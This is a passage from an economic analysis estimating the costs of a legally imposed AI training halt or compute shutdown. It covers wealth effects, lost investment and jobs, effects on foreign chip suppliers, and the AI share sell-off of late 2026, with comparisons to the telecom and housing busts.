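If households spend 2 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $20 trillion loss would cut their spending by $400 billion, twice the $200 billion of lost domestic investment. With the more realistic loss of $11 trillion, the two would be about equal. The effect on GDP would be slightly smaller than the table shows, because households would also buy fewer imported goods. It would probably be partly temporary, since McCluskey expects more than a third of the fall to reverse within a year.

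The economy would slow even if shares merely stopped rising. Brown estimates a total hit to growth of 1%, half of it from the end of the boost that rising share prices provide. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that flat household wealth, after inflation, would take about two-thirds of a point off GDP growth. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 over the second half of 2026 would have been enough to keep wealth flat.

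A much larger fall is also possible. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman calculated in November 2026 that a return to the share valuations of 2019 would erase about $25 trillion of wealth, or 80% of GDP. If households spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost, they would cut their spending by up to $500 billion. AI shares had already fallen a long way by then, however, and a halt would not be the cause of those earlier losses.

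### The telecom and housing busts

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared data-center investment with two earlier American booms. 鲍's *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports his figures.

| | Telecom and fibre | Housing | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share of GDP | 1.2% (2000) | 6.6% (2005) | 3.1% (forecast for 2027) |
| Rise to the peak | 0.4 points | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
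| Speed of the rise, per year | 0.15 points | 0.5 points at its fastest | 0.85 points |
| After the peak | The mildest American recession since 1945 | A fall of 3.2 points by late 2008, and a severe recession | – |

Slok worries most about how fast AI investment is growing, because investment that rises quickly can also fall quickly, leaving other industries little time to make up for the decline. By his figures, AI investment is growing nearly twice as fast as housing investment did at the height of the housing boom.

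The comparison is less alarming once imports are subtracted. American workers built the houses, and the United States made more of its own equipment in the telecom boom than it does now. If 75% of AI spending goes abroad, the spending forecast for 2027, 3.1% of GDP, supports domestic output worth only about 0.8% of GDP. Stopping all of it would remove a quarter as much output as the housing bust did, if all housing investment is counted as domestic. But housing investment took almost three years to fall by 3.2 percentage points of GDP, or about 1.1 points a year, and a law could stop data center construction within months. In its first year, a complete stop would therefore remove almost three-quarters as much output as the housing bust did in a typical year.

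Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, told the Minnesota radio station KAXE (2025) that unemployment rose by a couple of percentage points after the internet bubble and by more than five after the housing bubble. He blamed the larger rise on the shutdown of global credit markets after the housing bust. Households also cut their spending two or three times as much for each dollar they lose on housing as for each dollar they lose on shares, EPI estimates. By its estimates, a $20 trillion loss on shares would be about as large, relative to the economy, as households' combined losses on houses and shares between 2006 and 2009, but it would reduce spending by less.

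All this makes 2001 the closer precedent, though an AI bust may be larger. According to Krugman, the value of American shares relative to GDP at the end of September 2026 was well above its dot-com peak. He also notes that the Nasdaq's 70% fall after 2000 came in stages, with a pause between two large drops. If share prices settled a few months after a halt, investors could not be sure that the worst was over.

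### Why economists disagree

The FRB/US model is roughly symmetric, so Furman expects a reversal of the boom to lower growth by about as much as the boom raised it, but faster. He estimates that if the build-out ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. He calls this "nothing resembling a recession", but stresses that the estimate comes from a single model. In a November 12 discussion with Krugman and Bernstein, he added that stock market busts alone rarely cause recessions, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*.

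Krugman thinks that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than in 2001. He expects a painfully slow recovery, with high unemployment for several years. Yet in the November discussion he and Furman agreed on much of the mechanism. Both accepted that most of the lost investment would hurt exporters in Asia, and that the United States would suffer mainly through falling share prices.

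Capital Economics expects a retreat from AI investment to slow American growth without causing a recession. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that the retreat would take about 0.3 percentage points off growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Brown expects a gentle decline because companies and households would keep buying AI services and builders would finish projects already under way. After a training halt, most of that buying would continue, but construction would depend on the law, because a government could let builders finish their sites or suddenly leave many of those sites without a use.

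More optimistically, Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the workers and money that AI now uses would not otherwise sit idle. If nobody were building data centers, some of the electricians would be wiring apartment blocks, and the lenders would be looking for other borrowers. He therefore criticises people who subtract data-center construction from GDP growth and treat the remainder as growth without AI, because they hold the rest of the economy fixed.

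These forecasts differ mainly in how quickly they assume other spending would replace AI spending. In Furman's model, the Federal Reserve follows a fixed rule to cut interest rates as output weakens. Krugman said in November that a bust within two years would bring no extra public spending or tax cuts, because the White House and Congress would be unable to agree. Furman would not predict President Trump's reaction but thought he might want to sign stimulus cheques.

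Krugman's and Furman's forecasts also concern a bust in which investors discover that AI earns too little. A training halt would leave existing models on sale, and many of the companies that use them would be as profitable as before, so the downturn may be milder than Krugman expects. But a law would come suddenly, and managers might freeze all hiring until they know what the government will do next. Furman's model leaves this out because it assumes that losses simply mirror gains, so the downturn may be sharper than he expects.

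### How fast could workers and money move?

Some evidence suggests that AI has been crowding out other investment. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of commercial buildings other than data centers and power facilities fell by 13%, after adjusting for costs, and construction of factories fell by 22%. He also says the economy is at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. In such an economy, the central bank keeps interest rates high, and AI investment can grow only by displacing other spending.

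But AI cannot be the only reason for the decline. In June 2026, yearly spending on data-center construction was $21.5 billion higher than a year before, while spending on all other private construction was $101.6 billion lower, according to Mint. Builders who moved to data centers therefore account for at most about a fifth of that drop. Knightley points to expensive houses and mortgages and to the end of a wave of subsidized chip-factory construction. EPI also cites uncertainty about tariffs and deportations. A halt might lower interest rates somewhat, but it would not remove the other obstacles.

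Most of the lost orders would have gone to foreign factories, so the United States would have fewer workers and machines to redeploy than the headline figures imply. Money would move fastest, since a lender can buy a different bond the next morning. A developer who wants to build apartments needs land, permits and a contractor, so construction might not start until a year later. Even in Furman's simulation, where the Federal Reserve responds as it should, growth is lower in the second year. Yglesias is probably right about where the resources would end up, but a construction worker could be unemployed for many months during the transition.

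The Federal Reserve could at least respond to a halt by cutting interest rates. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that demand from data centers had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that AI-related price rises were large enough to raise overall inflation. A halt would ease that pressure, making it easier to cut rates. EPI notes that many homeowners could then refinance their mortgages at lower rates and spend the savings. EPI also blames the weak economy of the 2010s more on governments that cut their budgets too early than on the financial crisis itself. If that is right, slow recoveries like the one Krugman predicts are partly the result of policy choices.

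Suppose a training halt stops half of the $800 billion in spending, households lose $11 trillion on their shares, and they cut their spending by 2 cents per dollar lost. Demand for American output would fall by about $320 billion, or 1% of GDP. Economic growth of 2% would slow to about 1% if this happened in one year, or to about 1.5% a year if it took two. If households instead lost $20 trillion and cut their spending by 3.5 cents per dollar lost, demand would fall by $800 billion, or 2.6% of GDP. If that happened within a year, the economy would shrink unless other spending rose quickly.

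A training halt is therefore more likely to cause a sharp slowdown than a recession, provided the economy is otherwise healthy and lenders keep lending to other borrowers. The margin is not large, though. EPI's generous estimate was that AI's effects on share prices and investment together added close to 1% to GDP, and it judged that losing this quickly could come close to causing a recession.

### Output that interest rates cannot replace

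After a compute shutdown, the economy would also lose the AI services that people buy today. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), Bernstein put the industry's revenue at a little under $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP. Some of that revenue may be counted twice, because developers use part of what customers pay them to buy computing power from cloud companies. But the import adjustment would hardly reduce this loss, because the foreign chips that provide the services are already installed.

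If those services were worth the full $300 billion, and $200 billion of domestic investment also stopped, output would fall by about 1.6% of GDP before the wealth effect began. Share prices would surely fall too, the banks would be in more danger than after a training halt, and a recession would be hard to avoid.

Lower interest rates would help much less in this case, because they can encourage people to buy things like houses but cannot restore a service that the law has banned. Companies that used the service would have to do the work more slowly or pay more people to do it. Most could manage for now. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity is still small. A shutdown would do more damage once companies had reorganised their work around AI and let go of the staff who used to do it.

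## Who would lose jobs, and in which countries?

Construction workers would be among the first to lose their jobs in a halt, and they are probably the largest group whose work depends directly on the AI boom. Nobody knows exactly how many there are, because American payroll statistics have no separate category for data-center construction or AI development. As Richter (2026) explains in *Where Are the Jobs?*, the statistics sort jobs by the main activity at each workplace.

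### Builders

American spending on data-center construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). Construction Owners' *Construction to need 456k new workers in 2027* cites a rule of thumb from Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, that every extra $1 billion of construction spending creates demand for 3,450 jobs. By that rule, data-center construction provides about 363,000 jobs, or 4% of the 8.37 million in American construction.

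Goldman Sachs counts 212,000 data-center construction jobs added since 2022, with about 9,000 more each month, according to Barchart's *Billionaire Sam Altman Says OpenAI Was ‘Pretty Wrong’ About AI Jobs* (2026). This count excludes jobs that existed before 2022, so the two estimates may not be far apart. A range of 200,000 to 400,000 jobs seems reasonable.

The industry's claims are much larger. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* reports that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group formed by Meta, expects data centers to generate 4.7 million temporary construction jobs. That is more than half the number of American construction workers, so the figure must be a total over many years or include jobs in other industries.

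Even at 9,000 a month, data centers add 108,000 jobs a year. That is a large number for the construction industry, which Richter reports gained only 124,000 jobs overall in the year to October.

Most of these jobs would end even without a halt, because a finished data center needs few people. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) collects the companies' own forecasts for several sites.

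| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | More than 4,000 at the peak | More than 300 |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | 2,250 | 750 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | More than 6,000 at the peak | Hundreds |

The El Paso site is part of a $10 billion investment, so Meta is spending about $33 million for each permanent job.

If a halt cancels a data center a year before completion, the electricians there lose a year of work. Many of them would have gone on to build another data center, and they lose that work too. The total loss therefore depends on how long the building boom would have lasted.

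### Factories

The build-out has also created factory jobs. American factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 and added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026. In *October Jobs Report*, on his newsletter econjared, Jared Bernstein attributes most of the recovery to data centers. In those ten months, makers of durable goods, such as machinery and electrical equipment, added 131,000 jobs, while makers of other goods lost 30,000.

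Bernstein also counted jobs separately in the industries that supply data centers, including makers of structural metal, valves, pumps, cooling systems, computers and electrical equipment. Over a different and apparently longer period, these industries added 57,000 jobs, while other makers of durable goods lost 12,000 and factory employment as a whole fell by 11,000. Because the periods differ, the figures don't show that data centers account for 57,000 of the 101,000 new jobs. They still support his main point, since the suppliers grew while the rest of manufacturing shrank.

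A halt would not eliminate all 57,000 jobs, because pump factories also sell to water companies and makers of cooling systems can supply hospitals. The list also leaves out chipmaking. Richter describes semiconductor plants as having very high output and a small, highly paid workforce.

Phillips and Levi (2025), who head the trade associations for electrical manufacturers and data centers, say their two industries employ more than 1.1 million people. Most of those jobs have little to do with frontier AI, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many people would lose their jobs.

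### Data-center staff and AI developers

The best evidence on lasting jobs comes from *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Brookings, 2026), a study of about 1,500 American data centers by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright. Companies build data centers where land is cheap, power connections are good and the economy is growing, so employment there would probably have risen anyway. The study therefore compared places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. It reports a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, with no change in wages. The data end in 2024, before the largest AI campuses opened, but even those need only a few hundred permanent staff each.

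The United States has roughly 4,000 data centers, according to CBS News. If they averaged 50 employees each, they would employ 200,000 people in total, but many of them host ordinary websites and office software that would keep running under any kind of halt.

AI developers employ even fewer people, probably tens of thousands at most. A training halt would end many of their research jobs, but employees who sell existing models, support customers or work on safety would still have work.

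| Group | American jobs | Do the jobs last? | Training halt | Compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center builders | 200,000 to 400,000 | Only while building continues | Heavy losses if companies cancel sites | Nearly all jobs on AI sites |
| Makers of electrical, cooling and metal equipment | At least 57,000 added recently | Yes, if other customers buy | Some losses | Larger losses |
| Makers of AI chips | Mostly abroad | Yes | Heavy losses if governments cap output | Nearly all AI-chip work |
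| Data-center staff | Perhaps 200,000, many of them not in AI | Yes | Few losses | Most staff at AI sites |
| AI developers | Probably tens of thousands at most | Yes | Mainly researchers | Nearly all |

A slowdown would cost few jobs in any of these groups, because building and training would continue.

### How many jobs in all?

If a training halt stopped half of the $105.2 billion spent on data centers, as in the earlier example, construction would lose about 181,000 jobs, at 3,450 jobs per billion dollars. About the same number of people filed new claims for unemployment benefits across the United States in the week to November 28, according to *US-Arbeitsmarktbericht am Freitag* (2026), an article on aktiencheck. That was a holiday week, and the figure was the lowest since 1969.

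More jobs would probably disappear in businesses unrelated to AI. In the same example, demand for American output falls by about 1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the fall comes from households that spend less because their shares have lost value. A 1% fall in GDP raises the unemployment rate by about a third of a percentage point in Furman's simulation, and by half a point under a common rule of thumb. With about 7.1 million Americans unemployed and an unemployment rate of 4.1%, that means roughly 600,000 to 900,000 more people out of work. They would include waiters, shop assistants and car salesmen as well as electricians. Lower interest rates could save some of these jobs.

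### American towns and their taxes

US data centre construction is concentrated in a few states. Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures* names Virginia and Texas as key hubs. Large projects elsewhere include a $21 billion campus in Arkansas, more than $20 billion of Amazon sites in Pennsylvania and a $15 billion campus in Wisconsin, according to Construction Owners' *Data center boom powers 2026 construction*. Louisiana has Amazon sites and Meta's Hyperion.

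Cancelling a data center campus would hurt a small town more than a big city. If Microsoft stopped building in Pecos, a small town in West Texas, thousands of workers might leave within months, and local hotels and restaurants would lose their business. In Dallas, builders who left a data center could more easily find other work nearby. Oxford Economics reports that building costs in Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh rose more than 7% in a year, compared with 3.9% nationally. People who want to build homes or clinics in those cities might gain from a halt.

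A 2024 study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research body, found that data centers supported nearly 74,000 jobs a year in the state (cited by AGC, an association of general contractors). This is much higher than Bahar and Wright's figure because it includes construction jobs and the jobs created when workers and suppliers spend their income. Many of these jobs would disappear if construction stopped, even if every finished center stayed open.

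For many towns, the lasting gain from a data center is tax revenue. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that towns can earn a lot in sales tax unless they have given the company a tax break. AGC puts the peak revenue from one mid-sized site in Ohio at about $84 million a year. Companies pay sales tax when they buy equipment, so that revenue would fall as soon as building stopped. Property tax would continue as long as the building stands and keeps its value. Virginia would lose little sales tax on cancelled orders because it exempts data-center equipment, an exemption that cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings.

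A county that has borrowed to build roads or water pipes for a planned data center campus could be left with the debt but without the campus's tax revenue. Bernstein supports a pause on new data centers but concedes in The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* that it is "not costless to local economies". He hopes the pause would last less than a year, perhaps only six months, but a training halt could last much longer.

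### Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan

Foreign suppliers would lose more orders than American ones. If half of the $800 billion of yearly spending stopped, and 75% of that half would have gone on imports, foreign suppliers would lose about $300 billion of sales a year and American producers about $100 billion. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics expects an AI retreat to hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States, EconoTimes reports, and Krugman agrees.

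A halt would affect Taiwan mainly through TSMC. Under the earlier estimate, a cap that allowed only replacements for old chips would cut AI-chip production by almost three-quarters. Employment would fall by less because TSMC could switch some lines to other chips. Chip factories also employ few people for the value of what they sell, so Taiwan would probably lose more in profits, taxes and export income than in factory jobs.

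South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make memory for AI chips. Korean shares fell much further than American ones on September 14, but share prices are a poor guide to employment. SK hynix and Samsung also sell memory for phones and ordinary computers, and cheaper memory would help the makers of those devices.

The Netherlands and Japan are a step further back in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies sell chipmaking machines, and Japan also supplies wafers and chemicals that chip factories use up. Demand for wafers and chemicals follows the number of chips made, but demand for machines depends on how fast production is growing.

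Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines, replaces five every year, and plans to add 20 this year. It would buy 25 machines. If a halt ends the expansion but leaves existing production unchanged, it buys only five. The chipmaker keeps all its workers, but the company that builds the machines loses 80% of its orders. ASML, the Dutch machine maker, would lose a smaller share because it also sells machines for other kinds of chips. Even so, a training halt that left every chip factory open could be expensive for the Netherlands and Japan, which both export chipmaking machines.

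### China and the Gulf states

China has its own frontier developers, chip factories and data centers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would place much the same limits on Chinese researchers as on Americans. China would also have to give up whatever hope it has of overtaking the United States by training larger models, but in return, American developers would be limited too.

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states have put government money into data centers and AI developers. A training halt would hurt them mostly as investors, since a finished data center employs few people. In a compute shutdown, they would also lose the income from chips they already have.

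Only some of these governments would have to agree to a halt. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto, so both would have to consent. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan matter because they make chips or chipmaking equipment. Inspectors could not track new chips from the factory in a country that refused to let them in. China does not recognise Taiwan's government, so Taiwan might need a separate arrangement.

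The Gulf states have less power to block an agreement. If the chipmaking countries joined, they would sell chips only to other members, and a Gulf state that stayed out would have only the chips it already owned. Those could still be enough for a forbidden training run, so members would want the Gulf states to join.

Taiwan, one of the suppliers, might lose a larger share of its income than the United States, but the draft treaty would give it no veto over how long the limits last.

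### How quickly could people find other work?

Electricians who lost their jobs would be well placed to find new ones. Construction unemployment was only 3.1% in August, according to Contractor's *US Construction Sector Sees Steady Job Growth with 120,000 New Positions* (2026). Fortune reported that 92% of construction firms that were hiring in 2025 had trouble finding qualified workers. Across the whole economy, there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October.

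In January Associated Builders and Contractors forecast that the construction industry would need to attract 456,000 additional workers in 2027. If a training halt removed 181,000 data-center jobs, the industry would still need about 275,000 workers. But the forecast assumed that construction spending would start growing again in 2027. Bisnow's *Data Centers, Immigration Action Add To Construction Labor Shortage* (2026) reported that demand for building was down outside data centers. Spending on other private construction has fallen since. Electricians are scarce partly because data centers hire so many of them, so that shortage could end soon after a halt.

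Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, summarising a New York Times article, describes electricians' fears that the end of the boom will create a glut of workers and lower wages. Even an electrician who found a new job within a month could earn much less without the bonuses and overtime that data-center builders pay. The worst recent drop in construction employment came during the housing bust, between 2007 and 2011. Homebuilding collapsed and the financial crisis stopped many other projects, whereas a training halt would directly affect only data-center construction.

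People in less specialised jobs might take longer to find new work. The typical unemployed American had been out of work for 11.9 weeks in October, even though employers added 165,000 jobs that month, according to IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026).

For engineers, the evidence is mostly indirect. Employment in the statistical category "information", which includes software publishing and web search, has fallen to its 2015 level. Richter points out that many of the workers who left took jobs in finance or at scientific and technical firms. That suggests a good engineer can change industries, but a halt could leave thousands of AI researchers looking for work at once, and the draft treaty would ban some of the work they know best. Many would probably find well-paid jobs in other kinds of software, though seldom at a frontier developer's pay.

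### Furman's fear of permanent layoffs

Workers who don't build AI could also lose their jobs permanently. In November Furman said he was terrified that companies would lay people off in a recession, replace them with AI and never rehire them, according to IBTimes UK.

Suppose an insurance company could already use AI to do the work of five of its 20 claims clerks. In a good year the manager might put this off, because reorganising the office takes time and firing people is unpleasant. In a recession the company loses customers and has to dismiss five clerks anyway. When the customers come back, the manager no longer has those reasons to delay, and can pay for the same AI software instead of hiring five new people.

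The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found this pattern in earlier waves of automation. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) reports that 88% of the fall in the share of Americans working in easily automated jobs between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or in the months around them, though the period's three recessions lasted less than three years in total. Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* (2026) reports that Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, fears a recession in the next few years could bring much larger job losses than the one after 2008.

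This evidence shows when the jobs disappeared, but not whether they would have survived without the recessions. Many would probably have disappeared a few years later anyway. If so, a recession caused by a halt would make workers lose their jobs a few years earlier, and they might have to look for new ones when few employers are hiring, but it would not cause the permanent loss. Planet Money also notes that companies have less money to spend on AI in a recession, and that AI may turn out to help workers more than it replaces them.

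A training halt would not prevent such layoffs, because companies could keep using the models they already have. Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed* reports Goldman Sachs estimates that call center employment is already 39% below its long-term trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. Employers blamed AI for about 19,000 of the 75,321 job cuts they announced in November, although some may have blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

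Many companies could replace more workers without waiting for better models. In the November discussion, published as Krugman's *Bubbel Trubbel* (2026), Furman compared the newest models to cars that can go 1,000 miles an hour. Racing drivers want them, but for most people "the old one is perfectly fine". Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so existing models could spread much further. A training halt might even speed this up, because the chips freed from training would make AI cheaper to run.

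A training halt could make the job market worse in the short run. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was removing about 25,000 American jobs a month by replacing workers and adding about 9,000 by making others more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Data-center construction has softened the effect by adding roughly another 9,000 a month. A halt would stop much of this hiring, but AI could continue to replace office workers. In the longer run, a halt would protect people whose work current models can't do but better ones could.

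After a compute shutdown, employees of firms that cannot operate without AI would lose their jobs, though some of the people AI had replaced might get theirs back.

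## How much of this loss would happen without a halt?

In October and November 2026 AI shares lost trillions of dollars, and by then developers had already abandoned dozens of large data-center projects that year. No government had imposed a halt. If investors would have lost money anyway, the halt is responsible only for what it adds:

cost of a halt = loss with the halt − expected loss without it

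This example uses invented numbers to show the method. Suppose investors would lose $10 trillion in a halt. Without one, there is a 40% chance that the AI boom collapses and they lose $7 trillion, and a 60% chance that they lose nothing. Their expected loss without a halt is 40% of $7 trillion, or $2.8 trillion, so the halt adds $7.2 trillion. If a collapse were certain, the halt would add only $3 trillion.

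For equipment, the formula used earlier already includes this correction, because K is the equipment's value without a halt. If a collapse would have cut that value from $1 trillion to $600 billion, a training halt would destroy $222 billion in the middle case rather than $370 billion.

The loss on shares is harder to estimate because their prices already reflect the chance of a collapse. If investors see a 40% chance of losing $7 trillion and consider today's prices fair, they must expect to gain about $4.7 trillion on average in the other 60% of cases. A halt would take away those gains too, leaving shareholders worse off by the full $10 trillion. The missed gains are a forgone benefit, not a direct cost, but because of them, a likely collapse makes a halt cheaper for shareholders only if AI shares are overpriced.

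### The gap between spending and revenue

Jared Bernstein thinks the boom is "probably a bubble". He said in the November discussion, published as *Paul Krugman in Conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), that the industry had spent more than $1 trillion on capital projects since 2024, planned to spend about $6 trillion through 2030, and had revenue of a little under $300 billion. He estimated that revenue would have to reach $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the spending, assuming that investors need a return of about 10%, or even just 3% to 4%, on chips that wear out after five or six years. Kiplinger's *Why Anthropic's Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* (2026) reports that The Economist's estimate is about $3 trillion a year by 2030, and compares that to nearly 9% of all workers' pay in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

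A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the whole $7 trillion buys equipment that lasts six years. The owners would need about $1.6 trillion a year after running costs to recover their money with a 10% return, or about $1.3 trillion with a 4% return. The required return makes little difference because most of the income replaces what the owners paid for the equipment. Revenue would have to be higher to cover electricity, staff and research as well. These figures are somewhat too high because buildings last much longer than six years.

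Most of the gap comes from money that companies have not spent yet. By the same arithmetic, the first $1 trillion of spending needs to earn about $230 billion a year after running costs. Today's revenue, after the industry's other costs, probably falls short of that, but by less than a factor of ten. Bernstein's figures are therefore a stronger argument against the plans for 2030 than against the value of the chips already running. If he is right about the plans, a halt could save some money by stopping companies from building data centers that would be worth less than they cost.

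Even if revenue grows fast enough, the companies that built the data centers may not keep the profits. Krugman argues that investors have priced the hyperscalers as if each will earn huge profits for decades, like Microsoft, while Chinese models that anyone can download offer most of the performance of frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Furman pointed out that Claude will even help customers switch to ChatGPT if they find Claude too expensive. AI could also succeed with far fewer chips. Krugman suggested in *the chips are down*, published in July, that investors might be discovering that AI which needs so much computing power "is not essential".

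### Why the boom might still pay off

The industry's revenue would have to grow about 60% to 80% a year for four years to reach $2-3 trillion by 2030. That is very fast for an industry of this size, but some of its companies are growing much faster. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Kiplinger. The company's operating loss was $1.3 billion, only 4% of revenue.

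Furman agrees that AI companies have little to stop customers from leaving, but he distrusts his own ability to spot a bubble. In April 2017 he decided that Tesla was one, because investors valued it more highly than Ford or General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. He keeps his savings in a global stock fund, so he has not bet against AI.

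His other reason for caution is what he calls "small probabilities of infinity". A company can be worth a lot today because of a small chance that it will earn enormous profits. Suppose a share costs $100 and has a 90% chance of ending up worth $50 and a 10% chance of ending up worth $600. On average it will be worth $105, so it is a reasonable purchase even though the buyer will probably lose half the money. Furman thinks AI might be like this, in which case Bernstein could be right in 80% or 90% of possible futures and still be wrong on average.

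If Furman's picture is correct, investors would probably have lost most of this money even without a halt, and the halt would mainly take away their small chance of very large gains. That chance is a forgone benefit, but an odd one, because it depends on Anthropic taking over much of the economy, which is close to the future that many supporters of a halt want to prevent.

### What happened to AI shares and debt

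The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6 and then began to fall. Neocloud debt was already in trouble. Bonds that CoreWeave issued in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

On November 3 the Democrats won control of Congress, and voters in many places backed limits on data centers. Two days later, investors sold AI shares heavily. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the Philadelphia chip index fell as much as 11.2% during the day, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026). A week later NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, but the board soon reinstated him. On November 20 the Nasdaq fell another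 5.28%, wiping out its gains for the year. By then, seven large technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in six weeks, according to *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (The Standard, 2026).

Anthropic listed its shares during this period, on November 19. It sold them at $83 each, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, and raised a record $93.5 billion, according to Boursorama's *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre*. The company was briefly worth $2 trillion, but the shares fell below $74 less than a week after the listing.

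November 25 was the worst day for many AI companies. Chip shares were 43% below their June record that morning, and Alphabet was about 35% below its midyear level, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Prices began to recover later that day and kept rising into December. The table compares the low points with the latest figures.

| | Low point | Early December |
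|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100, compared with its October record | About 20% lower (November 25) | About 12% lower (December 1) |
| Nasdaq Composite, compared with its October high | About 18% lower (around November 20) | About 11% lower (December 3) |
| Anthropic, compared with its $83 offer price | 11% lower (November 25) | 28% higher (November 30) |
| Yield on CoreWeave's bonds | Almost 18% (November 25) | About 17.5% (December 2) |

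The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies, regained about two-fifths of its loss within a week, based on figures in The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York* (2026). finanzen.at's *Börse New York in Grün* (2026) reported on December 3 that the Nasdaq Composite was up 6.6% for the year.

The weaker borrowers did not share in the recovery. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* compares spreads, the extra yield on a bond over a safe benchmark. Over three months the typical spread rose by 1.18 percentage points for data-center projects and by about 5.6 points for CoreWeave, but by only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Project spreads also depended heavily on the tenant, rising by 0.61 points for a data center leased to Amazon and by 2.9 points for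 one leased to CoreWeave. A training halt would be most likely to bankrupt the weaker borrowers, so some of the defaults people would blame on a halt may already be on their way.

### How much of the fall belongs in the baseline?

Some causes of the fall were unrelated to restricting AI. Inflation was 3.8%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. The White House had announced new tariffs, and NVIDIA had its leadership crisis. Investors had also begun to doubt that the data centers would earn enough to repay the debt.

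But investors were also afraid of politics. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the new data-center capacity it expected the United States to add in 2028, Reuters reported. Losses from limits on construction would happen without a halt, so they belong in the baseline. But losses from fear of a halt are part of the halt's cost, even though investors bear them in advance. The sell-off of September 14, after Amodei called for a slowdown, probably reflected this fear. The November elections make the two fears hard to separate, since voters who dislike data centers may also elect politicians who would support a halt. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the whole fall from the cost of a halt.

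The fall also doesn't prove that a collapse was coming. Bernstein and his co-author Ryan Cummings think the bubble is deflating, but in econjared's *AI Bubble Update* they show that the first weeks of a fall are a poor guide to what follows. After the 1987 crash, share prices looked much worse at the same stage but recovered fairly quickly. In the dot-com crash, prices were nearly back to their peak after 125 trading days, then fell for more than two years. The late November rebound is consistent with either a recovery or a long decline.

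### Projects that companies have already cancelled

Companies had dropped 47 large data-center projects in 2026 by late October, according to Financial Times figures cited in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026). Local residents had fought many of the sites, and high interest rates and wary bond investors had made others too expensive. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned data centers were feasible.

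The construction lost in a halt includes only projects that would otherwise have been built. If the analysts' 35% figure is right, adding up every announced project would overstate that loss almost threefold. The same goes for the jobs and tax revenue that companies have promised to towns. But the 35% is one firm's judgment, and some developers who fail in one county will build in another.

### Krugman's $25 trillion

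Krugman based the $25 trillion estimate mentioned earlier on the "Buffett indicator", which divides the market value of all American shares by GDP, because he considers AI revenue too uncertain to forecast. At the end of September the ratio was far above its historical norm. If it fell back to its 2019 level, the shares would lose value equal to about 80% of GDP, which is $25 trillion when GDP is roughly $31 trillion.

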